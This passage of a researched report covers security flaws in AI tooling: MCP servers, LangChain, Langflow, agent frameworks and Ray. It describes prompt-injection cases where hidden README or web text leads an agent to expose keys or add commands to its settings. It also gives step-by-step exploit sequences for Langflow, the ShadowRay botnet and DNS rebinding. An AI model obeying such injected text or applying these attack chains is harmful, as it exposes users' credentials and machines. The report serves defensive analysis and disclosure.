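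Most software developers use Git to track changes to their code, and a repository is a folder whose history Git tracks. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection, for instance by hiding instructions in a project's README file.

- Users could start the server with a setting that named the one repository it should work on. The server never compared the model's requests with that setting, so a model could ask for any repository on the machine.
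- A tool for creating repositories accepted any folder. An attacker could have the agent turn the folder that holds a user's access keys into a repository, and then use the server's other tools to read the keys into the model's context.
- A tool for comparing versions passed its input straight to Git's command line, where text that begins with a hyphen counts as an option. One of Git's options writes the output to a file, so an attacker could overwrite a file of their choice, usually with nothing.

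With the help of a second tool, the attacker could also run code. A repository's settings can make Git run a shell command whenever it processes certain files. An agent that also had the Filesystem server could create a repository, write those settings and then use Git to process a file. Many code editors already let their agents write files, so this combination was not unusual. However, the published severity scores are lower than Cyata's title suggests. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the repository-creation flaw as medium, and the other two flaws received the same rating.

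Cyata first reported its findings on 24 June 2025. Anthropic marked the report as "informative" the next day, meaning it did not initially accept the problem as a vulnerability. In July the researchers sent a second report that demonstrated code execution, and Anthropic accepted it in September. The maintainers removed the repository-creation tool in version 2025.9.25 and fixed the other two flaws in December. In January 2026 they fixed another flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026). The tool for adding files to a repository had accepted files from outside that repository, so an agent might have published a private file along with a user's code.

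The Git server took about as long to fix as the Postgres server, but Git server users could install the fix. They could also learn about it from a vulnerability scanner, since each of the four flaws has a CVE number.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Security Policy* for the reference servers offered no rewards for reporting flaws but accepted reports through the company's disclosure programme. By February 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* stated that the repository was "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". The maintainers evidently still fix some flaws, since the CVE entry for the fourth Git flaw appeared that same month, but the policy gives researchers no way to report new ones.

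### The dispute over local commands

In April 2026 a larger argument began about the SDKs, which Anthropic does intend for production. An AI application usually talks to a local MCP server over stdio (standard input and output), which lets a program exchange text with another program it has started. The SDK starts the server by running a command from the application's settings, such as `python myapp.py`. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, pointed out that the SDK does not first check that the command starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, the connection fails with an error, but only after the command has run.

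OX found many applications in which someone other than the computer's owner could supply the command, the same weakness that AutoJack exploited in Studio. The web interface of Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote MCP servers, but Letta's backend also accepted local ones, so OX's researchers altered an outgoing request and ran a command on Letta's production machines. In Windsurf, a code editor, text from a malicious website could lead the agent to add an entry to its MCP settings, and the editor then ran the new command without asking the user. OX reports that it ran commands on six live platforms in all, and its research produced ten CVE entries.

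The dispute is over who should have prevented this. OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of the company, Anthropic replied that running the command was an explicit part of how local servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this account comes from OX. The only word Anthropic had put on the record was "expected", and it had issued no public statement.

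The MCP project has since explained its reasoning at more length in its *Security Policy* for the specification and SDKs. As of July 2026, the policy says that an application and a local server may run with equivalent privileges. A malicious server can already run any code because the user chose to start it, and the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants a server to have fewer privileges must isolate it themselves. This is a good answer to complaints that one side of the connection can attack the other, but it doesn't address OX's main concern, that a stranger could choose which command runs.

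OX proposed that the SDKs run only commands declared in advance, block dangerous programs by default, or require developers to set a flag with "unsafe" in its name before passing on a command that isn't fixed. It also wanted marketplaces to verify the servers they list. Anthropic declined all four proposals, according to flyingpenguin, but updated its security documentation to advise developers to use stdio servers with caution.

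A list of permitted programs would probably have achieved little. Flowise, a visual agent builder, already had one, and OX got around it in one step. The list included npx, the standard tool for starting JavaScript MCP servers, and npx has an option that runs any other command. OX and flyingpenguin both take this as proof that applications alone can't solve the problem. But a list inside the SDK would also have to permit npx, or the sample settings for Anthropic's own reference servers would stop working. The SDK would need to check arguments as well as program names, and would still have to let users run servers that nobody had vetted.

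The flag is a better idea. It would warn developers who build a settings page without realising that it lets visitors run commands, though it would not stop determined or careless ones. Anthropic is right that the feature is meant to start local programs, and the applications that let strangers choose the program were at fault. But they made this mistake so often that a warning at the point of use seems worth the small inconvenience.

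OX Security's figures should be read with caution. Its report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, counts downloads of the SDKs and of software built on them, and most of those copies will never accept a command from a stranger. The 200,000 servers are an upper estimate. According to flyingpenguin, OX identified 7,374 public ones. Smimite, a developer who audited his own MCP server in response, concluded that the technical finding was narrower than the headline implied.

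### A new owner for the protocol

By the time OX first made contact, Anthropic no longer owned MCP. It had donated the protocol on 9 December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) also received founding contributions from OpenAI and the payments company Block. Soria Parra (2025) reported in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* that developers were downloading the SDKs more than 97 million times a month.

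The transfer did not make it much clearer who is responsible for the reference servers. In April 2026 the repository's front page listed the MCP steering group as their maintainer, but the footer of the same page still read "Managed by Anthropic". The archived servers have no maintainer. The Model Context Protocol documentation now describes them as "for historical reference only". It advises people who install the maintained servers to specify an exact version and update it when a security fix comes out. Users of the Postgres package can't update to a fixed version, because the newest one on npm is the flawed release from December 2024.

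## LangChain and Langflow: experiment builders that became infrastructure

Unlike the Postgres server, which Anthropic abandoned while people were still using it, LangChain and Langflow now have companies behind them that release fixes. Both began as tools for experimenting with language models, and each could run Python code written by a model or by another user. That ability is useful in an experiment, but it remained when people put the tools on servers that strangers could reach.

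### From a mathematics benchmark to a chat box

In November 2022, Luyu Gao, Aman Madaan and colleagues published *PAL: Program-aided Language Models*. Models of the time often set up a word problem correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong. In the PAL method, the model writes a short Python program and leaves the calculation to a Python interpreter. Suppose a baker bakes 12 trays of 15 rolls and sells 140. To find out how many are left, the model would write something like this:

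```
baked = 12 * 15
sold = 140
answer = baked - sold
```

The interpreter returns 40. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, PAL scored 15 percentage points higher than a much larger model that reasoned in ordinary prose.

LangChain packaged the method as a component called PALChain. When a developer passed it a question, PALChain ran the model's program with Python's `exec` function and returned the answer. The `exec` function runs any code it receives with all the permissions of the surrounding application.

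This was a sound design for a benchmark. The researchers chose the questions, so nobody was asking for a harmful program, and a faulty one led to a wrong answer or, at worst, a crashed experiment. When the same system is put behind a public chat box, a visitor can ask for a program that prints the server's access keys. The model may well write it even when every part of the system is working as intended, since its task is to turn requests into programs.

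The first CVE entries appeared within months: CVE-2023-29374, from April 2023, covered LLMMathChain, a similar component for arithmetic, and CVE-2023-36258, from July, covered PALChain. LangChain fixed LLMMathChain by replacing Python with a library that evaluates only mathematical expressions. PALChain had to run real programs, so LangChain added a check that rejected code containing certain dangerous functions. The check missed some of the many ways Python code can reach those functions. CVE-2023-44467 described one way around it in October 2023, and CVE-2024-27444 described several more in February 2024.

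By then LangChain had moved PALChain to a separate package, langchain-experimental. It had begun transferring its riskiest components there in July 2023 to make the main library leaner and safer. Developers had to install this package separately, and its description warned that parts of it could be dangerous outside a sandbox. Ordinary installations of LangChain no longer included the code, but both later bypasses worked in the experimental package.

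It is unclear whether fewer people used the risky components afterwards. Downloads of the experimental package don't show which of its many components people ran, and a developer could restore PALChain with one more installation command and a changed import line. LangChain was later stricter with its table-analysis agent, which also runs Python. That agent won't start unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_code`, an option much like the flag that OX Security proposed for MCP.

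### How sharing a flow let strangers run code

Langflow appeared in 2023 as a visual interface for LangChain, meant for experiments and prototypes. Users connect components on a canvas to make a "flow", such as a chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents. The database company DataStax bought Langflow in 2024, and IBM bought DataStax the next year. Each component has its own Python code, which users can edit, so anyone who can change a flow can usually run code on the server.

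The first Langflow flaw that attackers are known to have targeted was in the endpoint (an address where a server accepts one kind of request) that checked whether users' custom code was valid. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), versions before 1.3.0 let people run code through this endpoint without logging in. The developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

Langflow's developers couldn't fix the next vulnerability the same way. Langflow's advisory on CVE-2026-33017, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), concerns the endpoint for public flows, which owners have opened to anyone with the link. The visitor's browser asks the server to build the flow by loading and connecting its components, and the server has to accept this request without a login. The request needs only the flow's identifier, because the flow itself is in the server's database. However, the endpoint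 also accepted an optional field called `data`, which could contain an entire flow. If a visitor filled in that field, the server built the visitor's flow instead of the owner's.

An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

1. Copy the identifier of a public flow from a shared link.
2. Write a new flow with one component, and put a command for the server in that component's Python code.
3. Send the identifier to the endpoint with the new flow in the `data` field. The server passes the code to `exec` while building the flow, so the command runs before the flow itself starts.

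The advisory recommended removing the `data` field, so that visitors could run only what the owner had saved, instead of requiring a login, which would have ended public sharing. Corgea's *Langflow* describes the same attack on the same endpoint under another number, CVE-2026-48519, so counting Langflow's CVE entries may overstate the number of separate flaws.

Servers without public flows were also exposed if they used the default settings. Langflow had an automatic login that gave an administrator's access token to anyone who asked for one. An attacker could use the token to create a public flow and then attack it. The automatic login also weakened the 2025 fix, since a stranger could obtain the login that the code checker now required. CyAN's *Week 34* (2026) reports that by August 2026 attackers were exploiting another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which led from the automatic login to remote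 code execution.

### Twenty hours from advisory to attack

Langflow published its advisory on CVE-2026-33017 at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. The security company Sysdig then set up honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do, running vulnerable copies of Langflow. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attack on them to 16:04 the next day, just under twenty hours after the advisory. Since the honeypots went up some hours after the advisory, other servers may have been attacked sooner.

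The earliest requests came from an automated scanner and only tested whether code would run. Over the following hours, other attackers listed the server's files, tried to install more software and copied its environment variables, where Langflow users often keep database passwords and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon's cloud. Sysdig recorded six source addresses in 48 hours and thinks four probably belonged to one operator and two to another, so this is evidence of perhaps two attackers targeting decoys. CipherWatch's *Langflow RCE CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within 20 Hours, Added to CISA KEV* (2026) described this as attackers harvesting keys from "compromised instances", which readers could easily take to mean real victims.

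The advisory in OSV includes a complete proof of concept, with commands ready to paste into a terminal, although Sysdig also says that no public proof of concept existed and that attackers built their exploits from the advisory's description. OSV last modified the record eleven minutes after publication, so the commands were almost certainly public long before the first attack. Sysdig is right in the narrower sense that it found no separate exploit repository on GitHub, but the attackers had much less work to do than its account suggests.

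The advisory listed every Langflow version up to 1.8.1 as vulnerable and did not name a fixed one. The fix appears to have reached ordinary users in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates to 14 April, four weeks later. In the meantime, users could block the endpoint or put Langflow behind a separate login, both of which Sysdig recommended.

CrowdSec focuses on a third flaw, in the endpoint that serves profile pictures. A stranger could request a picture with a specially written file path and read other files on the server, including the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec saw attempts from 275 addresses in the last two weeks of August 2026. If an attacker has already copied the key, the server's operator has to replace it as well as install the update.

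| Flaw | Endpoint | Disclosure | First known attack | Entry in CISA's exploited list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code checker | 7 April 2025 | By 5 May 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public flows | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 26 March 2026, according to CipherWatch |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Profile pictures | By 13 July 2026 | 19 August 2026 | Not listed by 27 August 2026 |

The delay in the last row did not protect the users attackers were looking for. Langflow had fixed the profile-picture flaw in version 1.7.1, and the March advisory already described 1.7.3 as the latest stable version, so anyone still vulnerable in August was at least five months behind on updates.

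By late August, six Langflow flaws were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768, which also let strangers run Python without logging in. The following month, the security company Rapid7 added six Langflow attacks to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing defences (Ferris, 2026, *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow*). Metasploit users can run these prepared attacks without understanding the flaws.

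Some of the newer flaws repeat the earlier design problem. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) covers an IBM advisory of 24 August on three flaws. One, in an endpoint that lets other agents use a public flow, again let strangers run code. Another let logged-in users get around a setting meant to disable custom components. IBM's bulletin of 28 October, which KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) summarises, lists two flaws that can be exploited without an account and have severity scores of 9.8 out of 10. A third let a user with few privileges induce Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write a component containing operating-system commands, which is close to the problem with PALChain three years earlier. Only version 1.13.0 fixed the October flaws, and IBM offered no workaround.

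### Why AI shortens the time, and who can keep up

An attacker who starts from an advisory or a software update has to find the faulty code, work out which request reaches it, write that request, and test it on a copy of the program. With open-source software, everything needed is public. Each failed attempt also produces an error message that helps the attacker correct the request. An AI agent can repeat these steps without a skilled operator and work on many flaws at once.

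Open-source developers have traditionally kept security flaws secret until a fix is ready. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that such embargoes now protect users less, because agents can build exploits from clues that are already public. A fix may itself be a clue if it appears in the public repository before it is released.

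There is evidence that attackers already work this way. In November 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) described Google's finding that criminals and state-backed groups were using teams of AI agents to speed up intrusions. According to posts collected by Intruder the same month, Microsoft watched an agent go from searching GitHub for leaked passwords to stealing secrets from a cloud account in five minutes. An internet address that Microsoft linked to the campaign also attacked a decoy Langflow server, apparently to steal keys for AI services. The attack used CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that Langflow had fixed nineteen months earlier. The attacks of March 2026 are weaker evidence, because anyone could have copied the commands in the advisory without using AI.

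Sysdig cites Zero Day Clock, a project which found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. The drop is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. Flaws from 2018 have had many years to attract a late first attack, while most of those from 2024 have been public for not much longer than 771 days, and some of their first attacks are still to come. Sysdig also sells software for detecting attacks in progress, so it has an interest in showing that patching is too slow. Even so, the gap between attackers and defenders is worrying. Sysdig says organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, whereas Langflow's first observed attacker needed less than one day.

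A project without paid staff has little chance of protecting its users before attackers exploit a flaw. Even if a volunteer confirms a report and releases a fix within a weekend, most users will still be exposed for weeks. Langflow belongs to IBM, yet its fix for the public-flow flaw seems to have come four weeks after the announcement.

Even small projects can publish the fixed version first and leave ready-made attack commands out of the advisory for a few weeks, which gives careful users a head start. AI shortens that head start, but the March advisory gave users none. Safe defaults are more reliable, because requiring a real login and having no public endpoint that runs code would protect even users who never hear about a flaw.

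AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws. Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point expects this to become normal, but in Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, he estimates that most significant projects will take one to three years to adopt it. He says that the process still needs maintainers' attention and that, in nearly all of the projects he had examined, he had not seen it working.

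### Old flaws in new frameworks

Tal was discussing a year of research that he and his colleague Yarden Porat presented at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. They looked for flaws in the agent frameworks themselves, which would affect an agent regardless of which tools its developer had attached. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) lists the six frameworks as LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Tal counts 21 findings and 12 CVE entries in the wider project, which also covered Cloudflare's hosting software.

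Most of the flaws were familiar. Tal told Claroty that many were caused by a missing check and were simple to fix. CrewAI, for instance, used an old PDF library to extract text from documents. Its developers apparently didn't realise that the library also processed fonts, images and compressed data, where an attacker could hide something harmful. An agent could trigger the flaw by reading such a document.

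LangGraph, an extension of LangChain for agents that have to remember earlier steps, is the best documented case. It saves an agent's state using a component called a checkpointer. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes an attack that combines two flaws in LangGraph. The first was that the SQLite checkpointer copied the field names in a search filter straight into a database query. If an application let users filter an agent's history, an attacker could write SQL in a field name and add an invented row to the results. LangGraph then unpacked that row as if it were a saved state. The second flaw was that the unpacking code could load any Python module named in the data and call any function in that module, including one that runs shell commands.

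In its summary for customers, Check Point said an attacker could gain "complete control of your AI infrastructure", and cited 46.5 million downloads a month. The technical report, however, limits the attack to cases where developers host LangGraph themselves, use the SQLite checkpointer and let users write the filter. LangChain's commercial hosting service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. LangGraph's documentation also recommends SQLite for experiments and PostgreSQL for production, so the people at risk were mostly those who had kept SQLite in production. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) notes that the advisory on the unpacking flaw said an attacker would first need some other way to plant malicious data, and recorded no known attacks.

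Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite flaw in three weeks, which stopped attackers from combining the two, and fixed the unpacking flaw in about three and a half months. Check Point published the details in June 2026, after both fixes were available. LangGraph's users, unlike Langflow's, therefore had time to patch before the details were public. Check Point adds that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in login, so developers have to put one in front of it.

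The finding about Google's ADK is closest to the problem of prototypes in production. ADK includes an assistant that helps developers build agents and can write files. According to Callahan, anyone who could reach the assistant could use it to run code without logging in. That would be a modest risk on a developer's own machine, but ADK's command for deploying an agent to Google's cloud published the assistant along with it. An attacker could then have taken the agent's access keys and cloud account credentials. Google's deployment command did the equivalent of what a colleague had to do in the support-agent example, which was to move the prototype to a server and change a setting.

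Google at first refused to treat this as a bug. It later changed the software and paid the researchers $3,133.70, though Callahan calls the fix partial. This account comes from the researchers and The Register, and morphic could not find an advisory giving Google's version. The initial refusal is hard to defend. Google could reasonably expect developers to protect a tool meant for local use, but not one that its deployment command put online without telling them.

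Google did not issue a CVE. Microsoft didn't issue one either for a flaw in Agent Framework that let one user plant code through prompt injection, which ran when another user returned to an earlier point in a session. Microsoft paid $10,000 and fixed the flaw, but explained that the framework had not yet reached general release. Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws in software that it also distributes for others to run. Tal told Claroty that Cloudflare's policy for the project was not to issue CVEs or advisories, and that the release notes for the fixed version did not mention the flaws. A company still running the January version would have received no warning from its scanner and seen no reason to update.

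## Ray: a research framework whose missing login was called a design decision

Google and Cloudflare fixed flaws in their agent software without issuing CVE entries. Outsiders obtained a CVE entry for the lack of a login in Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many computers. Anyscale, which develops Ray, replied that there was nothing to fix.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Ray for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and may need many simulations running at once. Some of them later founded Anyscale. Companies use Ray to train AI models and to run them for users. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies Anyscale has named as Ray users. In 2025, Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation, and the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch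 Foundation Welcomes Ray* presents it as one of three standard layers of open-source AI software. Although Ray is not an agent framework, it resembles an agent's runtime because it runs code on request with whatever credentials the machine has.

In a university lab, nearly everyone who can reach the cluster is a colleague with permission to run code on it, so a login adds little. Anyscale kept this assumption when companies adopted Ray, and relied on instructions in its documentation to keep strangers out. The dispute over that choice has lasted since 2023, longer than in any of the cases above.

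### How a job becomes a running program

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which do most of it. The head node provides a dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster, normally on port 8265. The same port accepts jobs. To train a model, a user's computer sends a request like this:

```
POST /api/jobs/
{"entrypoint": "python train.py"}
```

The `entrypoint` can be any shell command. Ray runs it on the cluster and returns an identifier that the user can use to fetch the command's output. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) sent a command that prints a machine's list of user accounts, and the list appeared in the job's log. The testers needed no password and used the feature as its developers had intended.

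Attackers did need to be able to reach the port. Ray can keep the dashboard on localhost, but the setting `--dashboard-host=0.0.0.0` opens it to every network the machine is on. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a post on Anyscale's blog, Saglam (2026) tells users to look for this setting in container images and in Helm charts, which are packaged configurations for Kubernetes. A team that uses someone else's image or chart may have an open dashboard without having chosen to open it.

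An intruder may also get beyond the cluster. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines had full permission by default to manage the customer's rented computers and file storage. Bishop Fox obtained credentials with these permissions through a second flaw, which Anyscale later fixed, and used them to alter a machine to give the testers administrator control when it next started. Someone who can submit jobs could try to get the same credentials directly. Ray had an optional mode that checked certificates, but it couldn't give users different permissions, so anyone allowed to watch a job's progress could also run commands.

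### Anyscale's case against a login

Bishop Fox reported the missing login to Anyscale on 28 August 2023. Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, sent two reports through a bug-reporting platform, which closed them because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional. The entry CVE-2023-48022 appeared on 28 November. Two days later, Anyscale said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four other reported flaws but did not regard this one as a vulnerability, "or even a bug".

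Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyone who can reach the dashboard already has that power, so the protection has to be outside the cluster, in a network that only trusted machines can enter. Ray's *Security* page still takes this position. It warns that Ray will run "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" without distinguishing between them. (A rootkit is malware that hides deep in an operating system, and an S3 bucket is a store of files on Amazon's cloud.)

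The company also feared that users might trust a login that was only a "facade of security" and stop isolating their clusters properly. It still accepted that a login could be useful as an extra layer, and promised to add one in a future release.

This worry is partly justified. The login that Anyscale eventually built uses one token for the whole cluster. A token is a long password for programs. According to Ray's documentation, this one never expires, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the user sets up encryption. Ray also doesn't isolate one user's jobs from another's. An administrator who put such a cluster on the open internet because it had a login would be making a serious mistake.

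Anyscale's argument compares a login with a well-built network boundary, but many users had neither. Even a crude login would have stopped a stranger from submitting jobs to an otherwise unprotected cluster. Anyscale would be right only if a login did more harm by leading careful users to relax their network controls than it did good by protecting careless ones. The company offered no evidence of this, and nobody appears to have measured it since. According to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), Anyscale also used this kind of login for its own paid service. That doesn't quite contradict its argument, because a hosted service needs a login and Anyscale's engineers could keep other protections in place.

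A network boundary can work well if someone is responsible for building it. *Implementing best practices*, from the software company Red Hat, describes a platform that places customers' Ray clusters in a controlled network by default. People who install Ray themselves have to do this work, and *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy servers for AI software, calls exposure the predictable result when they don't. Its second example is Ollama, a program for running language models. Ollama listens only on localhost by default, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to the whole network.

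### Did the dispute hide the flaw?

The public catalogue marks the entry as disputed because Anyscale rejected it. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Critics argued that the disputed status concealed the danger. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* relays their term "shadow vulnerability" for a flaw that doesn't show up in security scans because it is disputed and has no patch.

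The evidence for this is mixed, because at least some scanners do report CVE-2023-48022. Lucidworks, which includes Ray in its search software, tells customers in *Managing Ray Version Upgrades Security Vulnerabilities and Infeasible Resource Scheduling Warnings* that scanners "continuously flag" it. But users can't tell from the alert whether they are in danger. The same version of Ray is safe on a closed network and exposed to attack on a public one, and a scanner that only compares version numbers can't distinguish the two. Until late 2025, users also had no version with a login to upgrade to. A team that gets the same alert every week, with no update that removes it, will probably learn to ignore it.

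Testing whether outsiders can reach the port would be more useful. Anyscale released a tool for this in March 2024, after researchers found attackers exploiting the flaw.

### ShadowRay

The researchers worked for the security company Oligo, which named the attacks ShadowRay. Attackers had submitted jobs to open clusters and installed cryptominers, programs that use the victim's computing power to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. They could also read passwords and access keys. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports that the first miner Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. An internet address linked to it had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE entry appeared, so the break-ins may have started before the flaw was public, though this doesn't prove that they did.

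Oligo wrote that thousands of servers had been compromised, but told TechTarget that it had observed around 500 exposed addresses, perhaps belonging to hundreds of organisations. Both figures could be right, because one address can lead to a cluster of many machines. Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported malicious activity, but the victims were probably not its customers, because they ran the free software themselves.

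TechTarget also mistook Anyscale's new tool, which checked for open ports, for a form of authentication, and said it would be part of Ray 2.11 the following month. Ray's built-in login was still twenty months away.

That November, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign, in which a different group had assembled hijacked clusters into a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. The group worked in four stages:

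1. The attackers sent a job to large numbers of internet addresses, telling any server that received it to contact a site they were watching. A server that did so had accepted the job, so they knew it was open.
2. They submitted more jobs to measure each cluster's processors and search for Amazon credentials. When a job failed, Ray's own logs showed them why, and they corrected it.
3. They used Ray's scheduler, which assigns work to machines, to run their program on every machine in the cluster.
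4. They installed a miner that took about 60% of the processing power, to avoid attracting attention, and a task that fetched updated malware from the code-hosting site GitLab every 15 minutes.

The first three stages of the attack used Ray as documented. The attackers also disguised their programs as parts of the operating system, and Ray's dashboard could show graphics processors as idle while a miner was using them. Several groups were competing for the same clusters, and the malware included scripts to shut down rival miners. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to a GitHub repository, and when they lost it a week later, they opened another the same day.

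Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that a language model wrote much of the malware, because the code was full of needless comments and documentation. This is plausible, but people write needless comments too.

### How many servers were exposed?

Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in early 2024. Their count, the most quoted number from the second campaign, comes from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet for connected machines, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

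The article isn't consistent about the increase. One caption calls it tenfold, which would mean a starting point of more than 20,000 servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, but don't estimate how many. There could be many, because a decoy only has to imitate the visible signs of an open installation, as *InferD* points out.

Something similar had happened with Confluence, a program that companies use for shared documents. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Shodan listed more than 240,000 apparent Confluence servers, of which only about 4,000 were real. If the same proportion held for Ray, 230,000 listings would include roughly 3,800 real servers, close to Oligo's earlier estimate. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but the example shows how far off such counts can be. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *The strange case of Great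 honeypot of China* adds that a sudden jump in Shodan's data may also come from an error within Shodan, and that outsiders often can't tell when this has happened.

Nobody appears to have published an independent count of exposed Ray servers. Some growth is likely because Ray is very popular. In autumn 2026, pepy.tech recorded 15.3 million downloads of *ray* in 30 days, including automated ones. But the evidence supports a figure in the thousands much better than one in the hundreds of thousands. Even a few thousand would be serious because the machines are valuable. One hijacked cluster had a terabyte of memory, and others had Nvidia A100 processors, which cost $3 to $4 an hour each to rent.

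### An optional login and a rejected CVE

Saglam announced Ray's login on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its findings on the botnet. The login arrived in version 2.52.0 on 26 November. Once a user turns it on, Ray drops any request to the cluster that doesn't include the token.

The announcement said the login would ship as "opt-out", which normally means a feature is on unless the user disables it, but it was off until users set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck issued CVE-2025-34351 for this insecure default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

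The entry lasted six days before VulnCheck rejected it on 2 December at the request of MITRE, the non-profit organisation that oversees VulnCheck's work for the catalogue. The reasons recorded in NVD are that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022 and that it did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model".

The conflict is a fair reason, since both entries describe the same missing login. The other reason is more worrying, because if suppliers can use their own security models to define what counts as a vulnerability, they can avoid an entry by writing in their documentation that users must provide the protection. After two publicised campaigns, Ray's default did at least fit the CVE Program's exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known.

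The rejection left the public record inconsistent. The surviving entry describes versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, and mentions 2.52.0 only to note that customers can choose to use the login. But OSV's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) still described the rejected flaw as critical when the database last modified its record in February 2026. Two companies running the same version of Ray could therefore get different warnings, depending on which database their scanners used.

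### How a web page could reach a developer's own Ray

Ray 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that affected people who had followed Anyscale's advice and kept Ray on their own computers. A web page could send a job to a developer's local copy of Ray and run commands on the machine.

Ray's developers had anticipated that web pages might try this. A browser identifies itself with text called the User-Agent, which normally begins with "Mozilla", and Ray refused job requests whose User-Agent began that way. However, web standards allow a script to change this text. Firefox and Safari follow the standard, but Chrome doesn't, so the attack did not work in Chrome.

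The attacker also had to get past the same-origin policy, a browser rule that restricts what a page from one site can do with another. Attackers can evade it with a technique called DNS rebinding. DNS is the system that translates a site's name into a numerical address, and whoever owns the name controls the translation. The attack goes as follows:

1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's site, or a page that shows the attacker's advertisement. The browser looks up the site's address and loads the attacker's script.
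2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the site's name now leads to localhost.
3. The script sends a new request to the same name. The browser treats this as the same site and allows it, but delivers the request to Ray on the developer's computer.
4. The request has an altered User-Agent and contains a job. Ray accepts the job and runs its command.

SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity 9.4 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* page rates it one level below critical because the victim has to visit a malicious page. That is a small obstacle, since the victims are developers, who look things up on the web all day. Unlike AutoJack, the attack needed only an ordinary browser, not an agent.

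This is the best evidence against Anyscale's original position. The attack would succeed even if the developer's network were completely closed to outsiders, because the request came from the developer's own browser. Anyscale had worried that a login would make users overconfident, but in this case users trusted localhost too much. GitHub's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025), the advisory on the flaw, attributes it to the "longstanding decision" not to require authentication. Saglam, writing for Anyscale in 2026, called the token "a direct and effective control" against such attacks, since a script from another site can neither read nor guess it. He recommended turning it on in development as well as production.

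Version 2.52.0 replaced the User-Agent check with proper controls on browser requests. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27482*, these controls did not cover delete requests, so a web page could still erase jobs or shut down the part of Ray that serves models to users. A login would have blocked these requests too. Anyscale fixed the gap in version 2.54.0.

On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the main fix, CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam accepted that the listing was accurate and stressed that users who had upgraded were safe. Pepy.tech's download counts give only a rough idea of how many had not. Just over half of the downloads in a recent three-month period were of version 2.53.0 or later, but the site groups the remaining 46.7% together as "other".

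### Is the login on by default now?

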